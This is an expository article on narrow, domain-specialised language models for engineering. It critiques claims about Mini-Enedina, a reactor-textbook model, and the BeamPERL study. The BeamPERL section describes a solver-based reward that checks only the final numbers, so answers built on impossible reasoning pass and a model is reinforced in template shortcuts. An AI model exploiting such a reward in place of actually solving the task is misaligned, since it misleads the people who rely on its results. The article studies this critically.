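# Narrow, domain-specialised language models in safety-critical engineering: what they gain in reliability and what they give up

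## What a narrow model is, and the argument for using one

A narrow model is a language model that its developers have deliberately restricted to one technical field, such as beam calculations or reactor licensing. Developers train a general model, by contrast, on broad text and intend it to answer questions on any subject. General models sometimes give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, which matters far more in the design of a drive shaft than in a draft email. Supporters of narrow models argue that the restriction lowers the error rate within the field, and that a narrow model's failure outside it is a safety feature. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) makes both arguments. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory of autistic attention, in which a person focuses deeply on a few interests.

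Questions inside the model's field are in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain. Near-domain queries, which cause most of the problems, are out-of-domain questions that closely resemble in-domain ones, such as a question about a flat plate put to a language model specialised in beams.

### How developers build and adapt a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the network a passage and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining. The model learns which continuations are likely, but nothing in the procedure checks whether they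 are true, so it can also learn mistakes that are common in the training text.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific review of that name, recent gains come increasingly from this stage, but general models still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting objects.

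Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and in its full form it can move every weight. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B is a tall thin table, A is a short wide one, r is their shared narrow dimension and α sets the strength of the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3, a general model with 175 billion of them, by a factor of 10,000.

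Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Software fetches passages from reference documents and gives them to the model with the question, so the answer can be based on a current manual instead of on what the model learned in training. The model can still misread the passage, or the search can fetch the wrong one.

A solver is conventional software that computes a physical result from equations. A finite-element program, for example, divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and displacements across them. Developers can use a solver to generate training examples, score a model's answers during training, or check its answers afterwards.

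### What makes an engineering task safety-critical

Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, applies the term "safety-critical" to systems whose failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. Pacemakers and flight controls qualify. Knight also includes software that doesn't control a machine, such as the structural analysis program NASTRAN. Engineers assume that it is correct, and an error in it could lead to a defective building or bridge. The same reasoning applies to a language model that does shaft calculations, even though it only outputs text.

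Treating a solver as the final authority is risky because its errors can carry over into the training data it produces. Knight cites a May 1996 warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reactor operators about two finite-element programs for which users had reported 150 errors. The Commission did not know how nuclear plants had used the programs in their safety analyses.

The time available to catch an error also matters. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sort uses of AI by the significance of a failure and by the system's autonomy. An engineer can verify a design aid's output before anybody acts on it, but the regulators want that check to be robust because an unnoticed error could still affect safety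 significantly. There may be no time to check the output of a control algorithm. The regulators also describe a system that trims the maintenance schedule of a reactor's turbine plant. Less maintenance could mean more turbine trips, each followed by a reactor shutdown that puts extra demand on the safety systems, though someone estimating the harm of a wrong answer might well have put it at zero.

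### Four ways to narrow a model

Training from scratch on one field restricts a model most strongly. Leitão Filho and colleagues did this with Mini-Enedina, a small model for beam calculations on power-transmission shafts. Such a model is trained on nothing outside its field, and its developers control every training example. Leitão Filho and colleagues emphasise this control. Web text about physics mixes textbooks with misconceptions, science fiction and jokes, whereas a validated solver can produce thousands of worked problems that obey the governing equations. Their definition of a narrow model therefore requires training data from validated physical, mathematical or logical models, while the wider definition requires only that the model be restricted to one field.

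A narrow model has the disadvantage that it cannot draw on neighbouring subjects. Leitão Filho and colleagues propose that, for a model of fixed size, the advantage of specialising grows as the field gets narrower, but they assume that fields are sufficiently independent of one another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a toy problem in which that assumption fails. The task was to determine whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits was odd or even. Of 40 networks trained on this task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training mix also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the same bits, 27 of 40 succeeded. This shows that narrow training data can make a narrow skill harder to learn. However, Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that developers can train self-driving cars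 without a broad body of text, so the result leaves open whether a model could learn beam theory in isolation.

A developer can also start from a general model and remove abilities. Pruning deletes parts of the network that contribute little to the chosen field, and unlearning is further training meant to destroy particular skills. In distillation, the developer instead trains a smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs on the chosen field only. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlap within a network, which makes narrowing a model harder.

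Fine-tuning is weaker still, because most of what a model learned in pretraining can survive it. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of the method, lists reduced forgetting among the advantages of LoRA. This helps most users, but for someone who wants a model that can only answer reactor questions, it means the general abilities are probably still there. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists both catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities) and hallucination (confident invention) as possible results of fine-tuning on one field. Even when forgetting occurs, it does little to help, because a model that has forgotten its chemistry gives worse answers to chemistry questions without having learned to decline them.

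The weakest method leaves the model's weights unchanged and restricts what it answers, either by instructing it to answer only on one subject or by filtering queries with separate software. Instructions alone are unreliable. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models accept or refuse questions according to a set purpose, and the best of 20 open-weight models scored just under 80%.

This ranking orders the methods by how much general ability the model keeps, not by how safe it is. A model trained from scratch may know nothing outside its field and still answer every question, while a good filter may turn away nearly everything it should even if the general model behind it knows a great deal.

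### Capability and reliability

Capability is how many tasks a model can attempt. Reliability is how often it gives a correct result on the tasks it accepts, under stated conditions. Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for large models runs the two together, and they conjecture a trade-off:

R · C ≤ f(B)

Here R is accuracy within the field, C is the number of fields the model covers, and f(B) is an upper limit that rises with the computing budget B. On this view, a developer with a fixed budget can get more accuracy by covering fewer fields.

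They offer no proof. Even if the conjecture is true, it compares models built on equal budgets, and an engineering firm choosing between a small narrow model and a commercial general one is not making that comparison. The general model may have cost many thousands of times as much to train, which raises the performance it can reach. Michaud and colleagues, who would like to see strong narrow systems, open their paper by observing that the most competent systems in any particular field are currently general ones. That observation is compatible with the trade-off.

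There is better support for the simpler claim that a capable model can still be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control to identify four components of reliability: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad a failure can be. Models with the same average accuracy can differ on all four. Suppose one model always solves 90 of 100 problems and always fails the other 10, while another solves each of the 100 problems nine times in ten. Both are 90% accurate. The paper's consistency measure averages (2p − 1)² over problems, where p is the success rate on each problem, so the first model scores 1 and the second 0.64. An engineer can learn which ten problems the first model fails and avoid using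 it for them, but can't do this with the second, which may fail on any problem.

Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also say that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", which the argument for narrow models depends on. But they state this as a principle, before presenting any measurements, and it doesn't show whether a given narrow model is reliable in this way.

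### The expected-harm formula

Safety engineers usually define risk from two quantities. Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Definitions and Terminology* gives the stricter version, the expected value of harm, and traces it to a paper that Abraham De Moivre published in 1711. Leitão Filho and colleagues apply this idea to a language model that receives questions from several fields:

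E[H] = Σ P(q ∈ d) · ε_d · H_d

The expected harm per query is the sum over all fields d of P(q ∈ d) × ε_d × H_d, where P(q ∈ d) is the share of queries that belong to the field, ε_d is the model's error rate there, and H_d is the harm that an error does. Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that a narrow model has an error rate near zero in its own field and refuses everything else, so the out-of-domain terms are zero and little expected harm remains.

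A hypothetical example shows how much hangs on the refusal. Let every error do equal harm, and let 5% of queries be out-of-domain. The narrow model errs on 0.1% of in-domain queries and on every out-of-domain query that it answers. The general model errs on 2% in-domain and 5% out-of-domain. For 100,000 queries the errors come to:

| System | In-domain errors | Out-of-domain errors | Share of all queries |
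|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, answers everything | 95 | 5,000 | about 5.1% |
| General model, answers everything | 1,900 | 250 | about 2.2% |
| Narrow model, refuses 99% of out-of-domain queries | 95 | 50 | about 0.15% |

The narrow model is twenty times as accurate as the general model in its own field, but it does more than twice as much harm overall unless something stops it from answering questions outside that field. With these figures, it has to refuse about 59% of those questions to do no more harm than the general model. If it refuses none, it does less harm only when fewer than about 2% of queries fall outside its field.

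Refusing questions outside the domain also achieves little without better accuracy inside it. If the narrow model had the same 2% in-domain error rate as the general one and kept its 99% refusal rate, total errors would fall only from 2,150 to 1,950.

The formula counts refusals as harmless. A model that declined every question would have an expected harm of zero, and one that wrongly refused a tenth of the beam problems would score slightly better than if it had tried to answer them. An average can also hide a rare disaster, so Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of the overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

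The least realistic assumption is that all errors do equal harm, and relaxing it gives the claim about safe failure a definite meaning. Mini-Enedina tends to repeat tokens when asked out-of-domain questions, rather than refusing them, and Leitão Filho and colleagues point out that a user sees at once that such output is useless. In the formula, this lowers the harm per error but not the error rate. If obvious gibberish did a tenth of the harm of a plausible mistake, the narrow model that answers everything would drop from 5.1% to the equivalent of 0.6%, well below the general model. The reduction applies only to gibberish, so a beam model that answered a plate problem with a well-formatted beam solution would not benefit from it.

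The argument for a narrow model therefore requires both that the model be more accurate in its domain than the available alternative and that something enforce the boundary of that domain. The evidence on accuracy comes from the beam-calculation model, a model that learned from a solver's rewards, a compact model that proposes reactor control actions, a general model fine-tuned for the reactor operator examination, and specialised nuclear document tools that compete with general chatbots. General models that work with physics software test whether such accuracy requires narrowing at all. The evidence on the boundary comes from the beam model's behaviour on questions outside its domain, from problems that have no solution, from instructions, gates and certificates, and from attempts to remove a model's other abilities. A fixed output format alone ensures neither accuracy nor an enforced boundary,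 since a required field can still contain a wrong number.

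## A small model trained only on beam calculations

Leitão Filho and colleagues built Mini-Enedina to analyse power-transmission shafts, the rotating bars that carry torque from a motor to a gear or pulley. It has 37.5 million weights, whereas large general models have from tens of billions to more than a trillion. Training took about 23 hours on an Apple M4 Pro, a chip found in ordinary laptops, according to the model card, *Mini-Enedina* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026). An engineering office could run the model on its own computers without a network connection.

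Mini-Enedina is also the worked example for a definition. Leitão Filho and colleagues call a language model "monotropic" if it meets four conditions:

1. *Intentional domain restriction.* Developers deliberately train the model mostly or entirely on one well-defined field.
2. *Depth over breadth.* They optimise the model for that field and accept poor performance, or none, everywhere else.
3. *Grounded knowledge.* The training data comes from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
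4. *Bounded competence.* The model behaves predictably and verifiably inside the field and shows "explicit incompetence" outside it.

Anyone with access to the training data can check the restriction and the grounding. The claims that such a model has bounded competence and calculates reliably are about its behaviour, so they need tests.

### The training data

The training set consists of 60,000 synthetic problems in Brazilian Portuguese, divided equally among three levels. "Bachelor" problems require calculating the shear force, bending moment, slope and deflection along a shaft. "Master" problems also require calculating the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses at a point into one number, and comparing it with the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. "Doctor" problems add fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, which can break a shaft at a stress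 it would withstand if loaded only once.

A program called Factorium generated the problems. It drew dimensions and loads from realistic ranges and solved each problem numerically. It then checked the result against conservation laws and, where one existed, a known analytical solution. Only samples that passed every check entered the training set. Each sample contains the question, a complete Python program that solves it, the numerical results and a record of the checks. The average sample is about 10,000 tokens long, of which the question takes up only a few lines.

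Leitão Filho and colleagues mixed the three levels from the start, moving from 70% Bachelor, 20% Master and 10% Doctor problems towards equal shares. They did this because teaching the levels one after another can make a network worse at the earlier ones.

The model answers in a fixed format that separates the parts of a solution. The paper describes four channels, for analysis, reasoning, code and verification. The model card describes only two, one for analysis and a final one that contains the code, the results and a validation summary. In either format, an engineer can extract the code and run it.

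### What a check against physics involves

To calculate exactly how a loaded body deforms, an engineer has to find three components of displacement at every point inside it. According to *Beam theory*, a chapter of an online mechanics text, this takes a lot of computation and in practice can only be done numerically. Because a shaft is longer than it is thick, beam theory can describe its deformation by a few quantities that vary along its length, which takes much less computation.

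The older Euler–Bernoulli version of the theory accounts only for bending. Timoshenko's version, which Mini-Enedina learned, also includes shear, the sliding of neighbouring cross-sections past one another. *Computational mechanics of soft filaments* (2016) notes that both versions assume small deflections and give the same answer if the material is infinitely stiff in shear.

Take a solid steel shaft 50 mm in diameter that rests freely on a support at each end, with 500 mm between the supports and a load of 5 kN in the middle. Its greatest deflection is

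δ = PL³ / (48EI) + PL / (4κGA)

where P is the load and L the span. E and G are the stiffness of the steel in stretching and in shear, here 210 and 80.8 GPa. A is the area of the cross-section, 1,963 mm². I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and for a solid round shaft it is πd⁴/64, or about 306,800 mm⁴. The factor κ, about 0.9 for a round section, corrects for the uneven spread of shear across it.

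The bending term is 0.202 mm and the shear term is 0.004 mm, for a total of about 0.206 mm. Shear adds only 2% here, so an engineer could ignore it. But its share grows with the square of the ratio of diameter to span, and it would add 24% if the supports were only 150 mm apart.

The answer can be checked against what must be true of this shaft: each support carries 2.5 kN, half the load; the bending moment is zero at the ends and 625 N·m in the middle; and the deflected shape is symmetrical. These checks miss some serious mistakes. If the diameter changes from 50 to 60 mm during the working, the deflection falls to about 0.10 mm, less than half the right value, but the support forces, moments and symmetry stay the same because they do not depend on the diameter. Only comparing the deflection with the formula's result for the shaft in the original question would expose the error.

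Factorium ran its checks on the training data, but no comparable checks run when the finished model answers a question. The model generates the verification part of its response token by token, like the rest. Its training data also contained no examples of a failed check, because failed samples were excluded. A statement in the response that the solution passed verification is therefore very weak evidence that it did. To find out, an engineer has to run the code or do the calculation separately.

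### What the test results measure

Leitão Filho and colleagues tested the model on 6,000 problems that they had held back from training:

| Metric | Bachelor | Master | Doctor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.09 | How well the model predicts the next token |
| Structural validity | 100% | 100% | 100% | Whether the response follows the required format |
| Numerical grounding | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not defined |
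| Correct stop token | 97% | 100% | 85% | Whether the response ends where it should |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. To calculate it, a tester averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in a text, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens would score 10. A score of 1.08 corresponds to a typical probability of about 93% for the correct token.

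This score is close to perfect partly because it averages over every token in the solution, including lines of Python that appear in nearly all solutions. As an invented example, suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are digits that depend on the particular problem. If the model gives the correct token a 99% probability in the other 9,500 places, its overall perplexity can be 1.08 even when its perplexity on the 500 digits is about 4, which is as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options. Leitão Filho and colleagues agree that boilerplate lowers the score and that perplexity on the informative tokens is probably higher, but they don't report it separately.

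Experiments on other models show that a small share of the test items can account for most of such an average. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on the language around individual children. These models predicted speech from the surroundings of the child they were trained on better than other models did. Words absent from the training text made up only 6.2% of the words tested but accounted for 94.8% of this advantage.

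One reason to expect Mini-Enedina to have trouble with numbers is that it uses byte-pair encoding, a common way of splitting text into tokens that gives frequent strings of characters their own token. This can split a number or a unit at arbitrary places. Three months after the Mini-Enedina paper, *TOTEN* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) argued that this damages quantitative reasoning because errors from split quantities spread through everything that follows. It cites earlier work in which treating numerals separately reduced perplexity on numerical text by a factor of 100 to 10,000. *TOTEN* proposes software that recognises a quantity such as "50 mm" as a single item before a language model receives it. On the paper's own benchmark of 800 cases, the software reconstructed 78% of the numbers correctly, against 34% for the best existing tool, but the paper did not test whether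 this improves a language model's answers.

Structural validity, listed in the model card as "valid Harmony structure", measures only whether a response follows the Harmony output format. A response that gave a deflection of 2.06 mm instead of 0.206 mm would still pass.

"Numerical grounding" sounds more like a measure of correctness. It might mean that the response contains a block of numerical results, that those results agree with the rest of the response, or that they match the solver's. Only the last would show that the numbers are right. Leitão Filho and colleagues state that an algorithm verified the metric, but not what the algorithm compared. The model card omits the metric from its results and uses the phrase to describe the Python code in a response. It also lists numerical accuracy "limited by tokenization granularity" among the model's limitations, which would be surprising if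 every number in 6,000 solutions had matched the solver's.

None of the four metrics clearly measures whether the model gets the right answer. Even a perfect score on 6,000 problems can't rule out a small failure rate. More fundamentally, the perfect scores here may not measure physical correctness at all.

Numerical accuracy would be easy to measure directly, since the solver can supply the correct deflection, stress and safety factor for every test problem. *Physics-informed neural networks for solving forward and inverse problems* (2023) reports the absolute error in deflection and cross-section rotation for a different kind of network, one that outputs a beam's deflection instead of writing text about it. For Mini-Enedina, the equivalent would be the share of answers within, say, 1% of the solver's value, both for the numbers printed in the response and for those its code produces.

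At Doctor level, 15% of responses do not end correctly, which is about 300 of 2,000 if the three levels have equal shares of the test set. Leitão Filho and colleagues attribute this to length. Doctor samples average about 12,750 tokens, and the model can handle at most 14,336. The failures are concerning because they concentrate in fatigue, where a faulty analysis could let a shaft that passes a simple strength check break in service. All of these responses still count as structurally valid, so the format check apparently doesn't test how a response ends.

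Stopping also depends heavily on the user's settings. People often turn on a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, to prevent loops. According to the model card, turning on this penalty and two other techniques cuts the rate of correct stopping from 94% to 8%. This may be because a beam solution has to reuse the same variable names and table entries throughout. The weights are identical in both cases, so the published results hold only for the recommended settings.

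### Questions outside beam theory

To test bounded competence, Leitão Filho and colleagues asked Mini-Enedina about historical events, literary interpretation and general physics. The model responded with repetitive, incoherent text. They do not report how many questions they asked or how many responses failed this way.

They concede that producing gibberish is not graceful degradation in the strict engineering sense, which would require an explicit refusal. Obvious gibberish may warn a human reader, but it helps less if another program extracts a number from the output and passes it on. By their own account, a model with bounded competence "refuses to answer outside its domain". Mini-Enedina doesn't refuse anything, so it does not fully meet the fourth condition of the definition it is supposed to illustrate.

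The repetition may not have much to do with specialisation either. Under the model card's instructions, the model picks the most probable token at every step, with no repetition penalty. Language models, especially small ones, are prone to loops with these settings. A question about literature is also very unlike Mini-Enedina's training text, so a sensible sentence would have been surprising.

Near-domain queries would be a much harder test, and the paper reports no results for them. Leitão Filho and colleagues state that the model cannot analyse plates, shells or nonlinear materials, and they describe these restrictions as features, but they do not report what happens when somebody asks it to. They argue that a model trained on only one field will represent other inputs differently, which should make those inputs easier to detect. This argument is plausible for a question about a novel but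 much weaker for a question about a steel plate. The plate question would include a thickness in millimetres, a load in kilonewtons and supports at the edges, so it would share most of its vocabulary with a shaft problem.

According to its model card, Mini-Enedina may do poorly on support conditions or load combinations absent from its training data. Suppose the training set had no shafts clamped at one end and free at the other, and a user described one with the same dimensions as before and the 5 kN load at its free end. The correct bending deflection is PL³/(3EI), or 3.2 mm. If the model treated it as the familiar case of a shaft with two supports, it would report 0.2 mm, too small by a factor of 16. The response could still have every required part, including code that runs and a report of successful verification. Nobody has shown that Mini-Enedina makes this mistake, but the published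 tests would not have detected it.

Leitão Filho and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They ask where beam analysis ends and general structural mechanics begins, and describe a formal decision boundary for the model as an open engineering problem. Until one exists, users have to judge whether a question falls within the model's domain, and users who can do this reliably may not need much help with beam calculations.

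### Does narrowing make the model more reliable?

The conjectured trade-off between accuracy and breadth, R · C ≤ f(B), limits accuracy only when a model covers more than f(B) fields, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Nobody knows the form of f, but if some computing budget gave f(B) = 100, a model could cover 80 fields with perfect accuracy and would gain nothing by covering only one. The conjecture therefore favours narrow models when computing power is scarce, but it doesn't imply that a very large general model has to be less accurate about beams.

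Leitão Filho and colleagues cite two older results as theoretical support for the conjecture, which is consistent with both. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no learning method beats another on average across all possible problems. But that average includes countless problems without any pattern, whereas engineering fields share a great deal of mathematics, and learning one can help with the next. The bias-variance trade-off concerns how flexible a model should be for the amount of data available, not how many fields it should cover.

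Their practical examples are stronger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, show that specialised systems can make major advances in their fields. But neither is a language model, and both predict physical quantities directly, so they may be a better argument for physical models than for narrow language models.

Mini-Enedina adds little evidence for a trade-off, because it is one model, with one budget and one field, and its numerical accuracy is unknown. A proper test would involve training several models with equal computing power, for example one on beams alone, one on beams and plates, and one on all of structural mechanics, and comparing their errors on the same beam problems. Leitão Filho and colleagues predict that a model with a billion weights trained on structural mechanics would outperform a general model a hundred times larger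 on structural problems, but they acknowledge that this still needs direct testing.

They also acknowledge that they did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same 60,000 samples. If the fine-tuned model did just as well, the training data would explain the accuracy, and excluding everything else would have brought no gain. Without this comparison, their claim that the model performs well "because of" its small size has no support. They rely on a 2023 study of ChatGPT's mathematical abilities to show that general models are weak at engineering calculations, but that study is several generations out of date. A general model fine-tuned for the reactor operator examination in nuclear engineering provides a better comparison.

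Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps in their testing. No engineer reviewed the model's answers, and the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems and used the same wording templates. A practising engineer might give the diameter in inches, mention the material only by its trade name or leave out a dimension. They accept that their results may overestimate how useful the model would be in practice.

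### What the model adds to the solver

Mini-Enedina learned from a solver that already gives the right answer, so it is fair to ask why anyone would use the model instead. The solver handles a simple shaft almost instantly and returns the same result every time, and a model trained to imitate it can at best match it. Some neural networks are useful because they replace simulations that take hours, but beam theory is already the quick alternative to a full three-dimensional calculation.

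The best argument for using Mini-Enedina is that it sets up the calculation. A solver needs exact inputs in a particular form, whereas Mini-Enedina accepts a description in ordinary Portuguese and writes a program for that problem. An engineer can read the program, change a diameter and run it again. The numbers then come from running the code, so any wrong digits the model printed in its response matter much less. The model card lists generating complete, executable solver code among the intended uses, along with engineering education.

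This is a reasonable case for the model, but it changes what needs testing. The important figures are now how often the code runs, how often it describes the shaft the user had in mind and how often it returns the correct result, and the paper gives none of them. The main task is now understanding the user's description, and questions built from templates are a poor test of that. There are also simpler alternatives. A web form with boxes for the diameter, span, load and supports would feed the same solver without the risk of misreading, and a general model that can call physics software would also accept free text.

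The model card recommends independent verification of the outputs in safety-critical applications. An engineer who follows that advice does the calculation a second time by other means, so the model mainly saves the time spent writing the first version. That may be worthwhile for a student or early in design, but saying that the model saves time is a much smaller claim than saying that its answers are reliable enough to use.

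### A model trained on one reactor textbook

Mini-Enedina's fluency also depends on the solver, which made it possible to produce 621 million tokens of worked problems in a uniform style, as much text as several thousand books. Most technical fields have no comparable source. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training a model from scratch on a single book.

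Anwar and colleagues, several of whom work at Ontario Power Generation, wanted to show that a nuclear operator could train a model entirely on its own equipment, because operators hold confidential documents that they can't send to an outside company. They used *Essential CANDU*, an open textbook of more than 20 chapters about the Canadian heavy-water reactor that covers topics from neutron physics to regulation. The network has 12 layers, and its dimensions imply over 120 million weights, at least three times as many as Mini-Enedina has. It can take in only 256 tokens at once, a limit they accepted so that the model would fit on a single graphics processor.

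Anwar and colleagues trained the model for 20 passes through the training text, then gave it the beginnings of sentences about reactors to continue. The output included appropriate terms such as "decay reactions" and "Darlington", the name of a nuclear plant in Ontario, but it often stopped making logical sense after a few tokens. They did not measure factual accuracy, and there was little point in doing so with text of this quality.

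Anwar and colleagues attribute the result to the compact model and the small, noisy dataset. Mini-Enedina is even smaller, so the data is the more likely cause. A textbook explains most things once, in varied prose, while Factorium's 60,000 samples repeat the same kinds of calculation with different numbers. Training from scratch on one field seems to need either an enormous amount of text or very regular text, and a solver can provide both.

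The comparison also weakens the case for treating incoherent output as a sign that a question is outside a model's competence. The CANDU model produced broken text about reactors, its own field. A model can produce such text wherever its training was insufficient, and it may just as well answer a question close to its field fluently but incorrectly.

For their next version, Anwar and colleagues suggest taking a small pretrained general model such as GPT-2, training it further on nuclear documents and then fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They expect it to learn faster and more accurately because it could already write English. An operator could still keep its confidential documents in-house, but would no longer control all of the model's training data.

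## A model rewarded by a solver that learned templates

Mini-Enedina learned by imitating a solver's worked solutions. A solver can also mark a model's own attempts, which requires no worked solutions. *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way. It is a general model with about 1.5 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study tested whether exact feedback on the final answer would teach the model statics or only a procedure that happens to give the right numbers.

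Hage and Buehler report in their abstract a 66.7% improvement in first-attempt success. The model could handle more loads than it had seen in training but failed when the supports moved, even though the same equations apply. They conclude that it had learned solution templates instead of the equations. Their results fit this explanation but come from too few beams to prove it.

The model's only task was to calculate support reactions, the forces the supports exert to hold a loaded beam in place. For a beam on two supports, two conditions determine these forces: the reactions must add up to the total load, and the turning effects (force times distance) about any point must cancel. Engineers calculate the reactions first because they need them to find the beam's internal forces and deflections.

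### The training loop

Hage and Buehler generated 189 beams by combining three lengths, three loads and 21 load positions. Every beam carried a single load and had a support at each end. SymBeam, an open-source solver, calculated the exact reactions, and another language model worded a question about each beam in four ways. One training run covered 360 questions.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Each step works as follows:

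1. The model receives eight questions and writes four answers to each. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the numbers from the box in which the model has to put its final answer and compares them with SymBeam's. An answer earns two thirds of a point if every number matches and one third for following the required layout.
3. The program scores each answer against the others for the same question. The score is (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward, μ is the mean of the four rewards and σ is their standard deviation.
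4. An update makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and those in answers with negative scores less probable. It changes only the 36.9 million weights that LoRA adds, which is almost as many as Mini-Enedina has in total.

Suppose all four answers follow the layout but only one has the right reactions. Their rewards are 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, so the correct answer scores +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four were wrong, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore only works on a model that already gets some answers right. Hage and Buehler first tried small models with no training in reasoning, and these made little progress.

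The program does not check the reasoning. In one answer that Hage and Buehler present as correct, the model states that a downward load of 13P (P is the unit of load) produces a reaction of 6.175P downward at one support and 6.825P upward at the other. These forces can't hold up the load, but the two numbers match SymBeam's, so the answer passes. The program also ignores which number belongs to which support, so an answer with the two reactions swapped would pass. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in other tasks, where correct final answers rested on flawed reasoning. Rewarding such answers reinforces shortcuts that don't generalise.

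### Two more beams out of 24

The test set contained 24 beams with a length and load that did not occur in training. The model answered each question seven times.

| Measure | Before training | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| At least one of seven correct | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| At least four of seven correct | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

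The 66.7% improvement therefore amounts to two more beams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hage and Buehler also picked the best of nine saved versions by its score on these same 24 beams, which favours a version that scored well by chance. They say they designed the set to compare types of beam, not to estimate performance statistically.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with mechanics. The marking program reads only the boxed answer, so the original model got no credit for correct reactions it wrote elsewhere. Hage and Buehler show such an answer and attribute the early gains mainly to better formatting. The average training reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 over the first 120 questions and then levelled off.

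The results differ by type of beam:

| Type of beam | Number | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| One load, supports at both ends | 4 | First-attempt success rose to 50%; the share solved at least once in seven stayed at about 50% |
| Several loads, supports at both ends | 8 | The share solved at least once in seven rose throughout |
| One or two loads, one or both supports moved inwards | 12 | Performance peaked after 80 to 120 questions, then fell |

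Only the first four beams resemble the training data. The model became more consistent on the two of these that it had sometimes solved before, usually solving them by the end, but it still failed on the other two. To an engineer, though, all 24 beams are ordinary statics problems, and a beam model should be able to solve them. SymBeam can solve all of them exactly. Hage and Buehler did not test a larger general model, so their results do not show whether narrowing a small model is better than using a larger one.

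### When a support moves

A 4 m beam carries a 12 kN load 1 m from its left end. If the supports are at the two ends, balancing the turning effects about the left end gives a right-hand reaction of 12 × 1 / 4 = 3 kN, which leaves 9 kN for the left support. If the right support moves to 3 m from the left end, its reaction becomes 12 × 1 / 3 = 4 kN, and the left support carries 8 kN.

A model that had learned to divide by the length of the beam would answer 9 and 3 kN in both cases. In the second case, this understates the force on the right support by a quarter. The two forces still add up to 12 kN, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. Checking the turning effects about the left support would reveal it, because the load exerts 12 kN·m and a 3 kN reaction at 3 m exerts only 9 kN·m in the other direction.

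The error can be more serious when the load is beyond the support. If the 12 kN load were at the right-hand end of the same beam, 1 m past the support, the right support would carry 16 kN and the left one would have to hold the beam down with 4 kN. The template gives 12 kN on the right and nothing on the left, so it doesn't show that the beam could lift off the left support. According to the test set's description, four of the 12 beams with moved supports have a single load beyond a support.

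The model could not have learned to avoid this mistake from its training data, because every training beam was as long as the distance between its supports. Dividing by the beam's length or by the distance between supports earned the same reward. A more precise solver would not have helped, because both rules gave exactly the right answer to every training question.

Adding more loads to the beam doesn't distinguish the two rules either. Each support's reaction to several loads is the sum of its reactions to each load alone, so a model can repeat the one-load procedure and add up the results. The model's progress on beams with several loads could therefore come from a template.

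Even so, the evidence that the model used this particular template is indirect. Hage and Buehler infer it from the pattern of successes and failures, and call it a hypothesis in their discussion. They could test it by comparing the model's wrong answers with those the end-support rule would give, but they do not report this comparison. The failure they show in full is different, because the final version of the model starts a sensible calculation and then produces pages of gibberish in several languages.

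The paper's example of success with moved supports doesn't settle the question either. The load is at the midpoint of both the beam and the span between the supports, so each support carries half and the end-support rule also gives the right answer. The model's reasoning counts somewhat in its favour, because the model reached a contradiction, started again from the other support and used the correct distance of 7.2 units. But the marking program would have accepted the answer without that reasoning. Of the 12 beams with moved supports, the end-support rule gives the right reactions for two, and halving the total load gives them for four.

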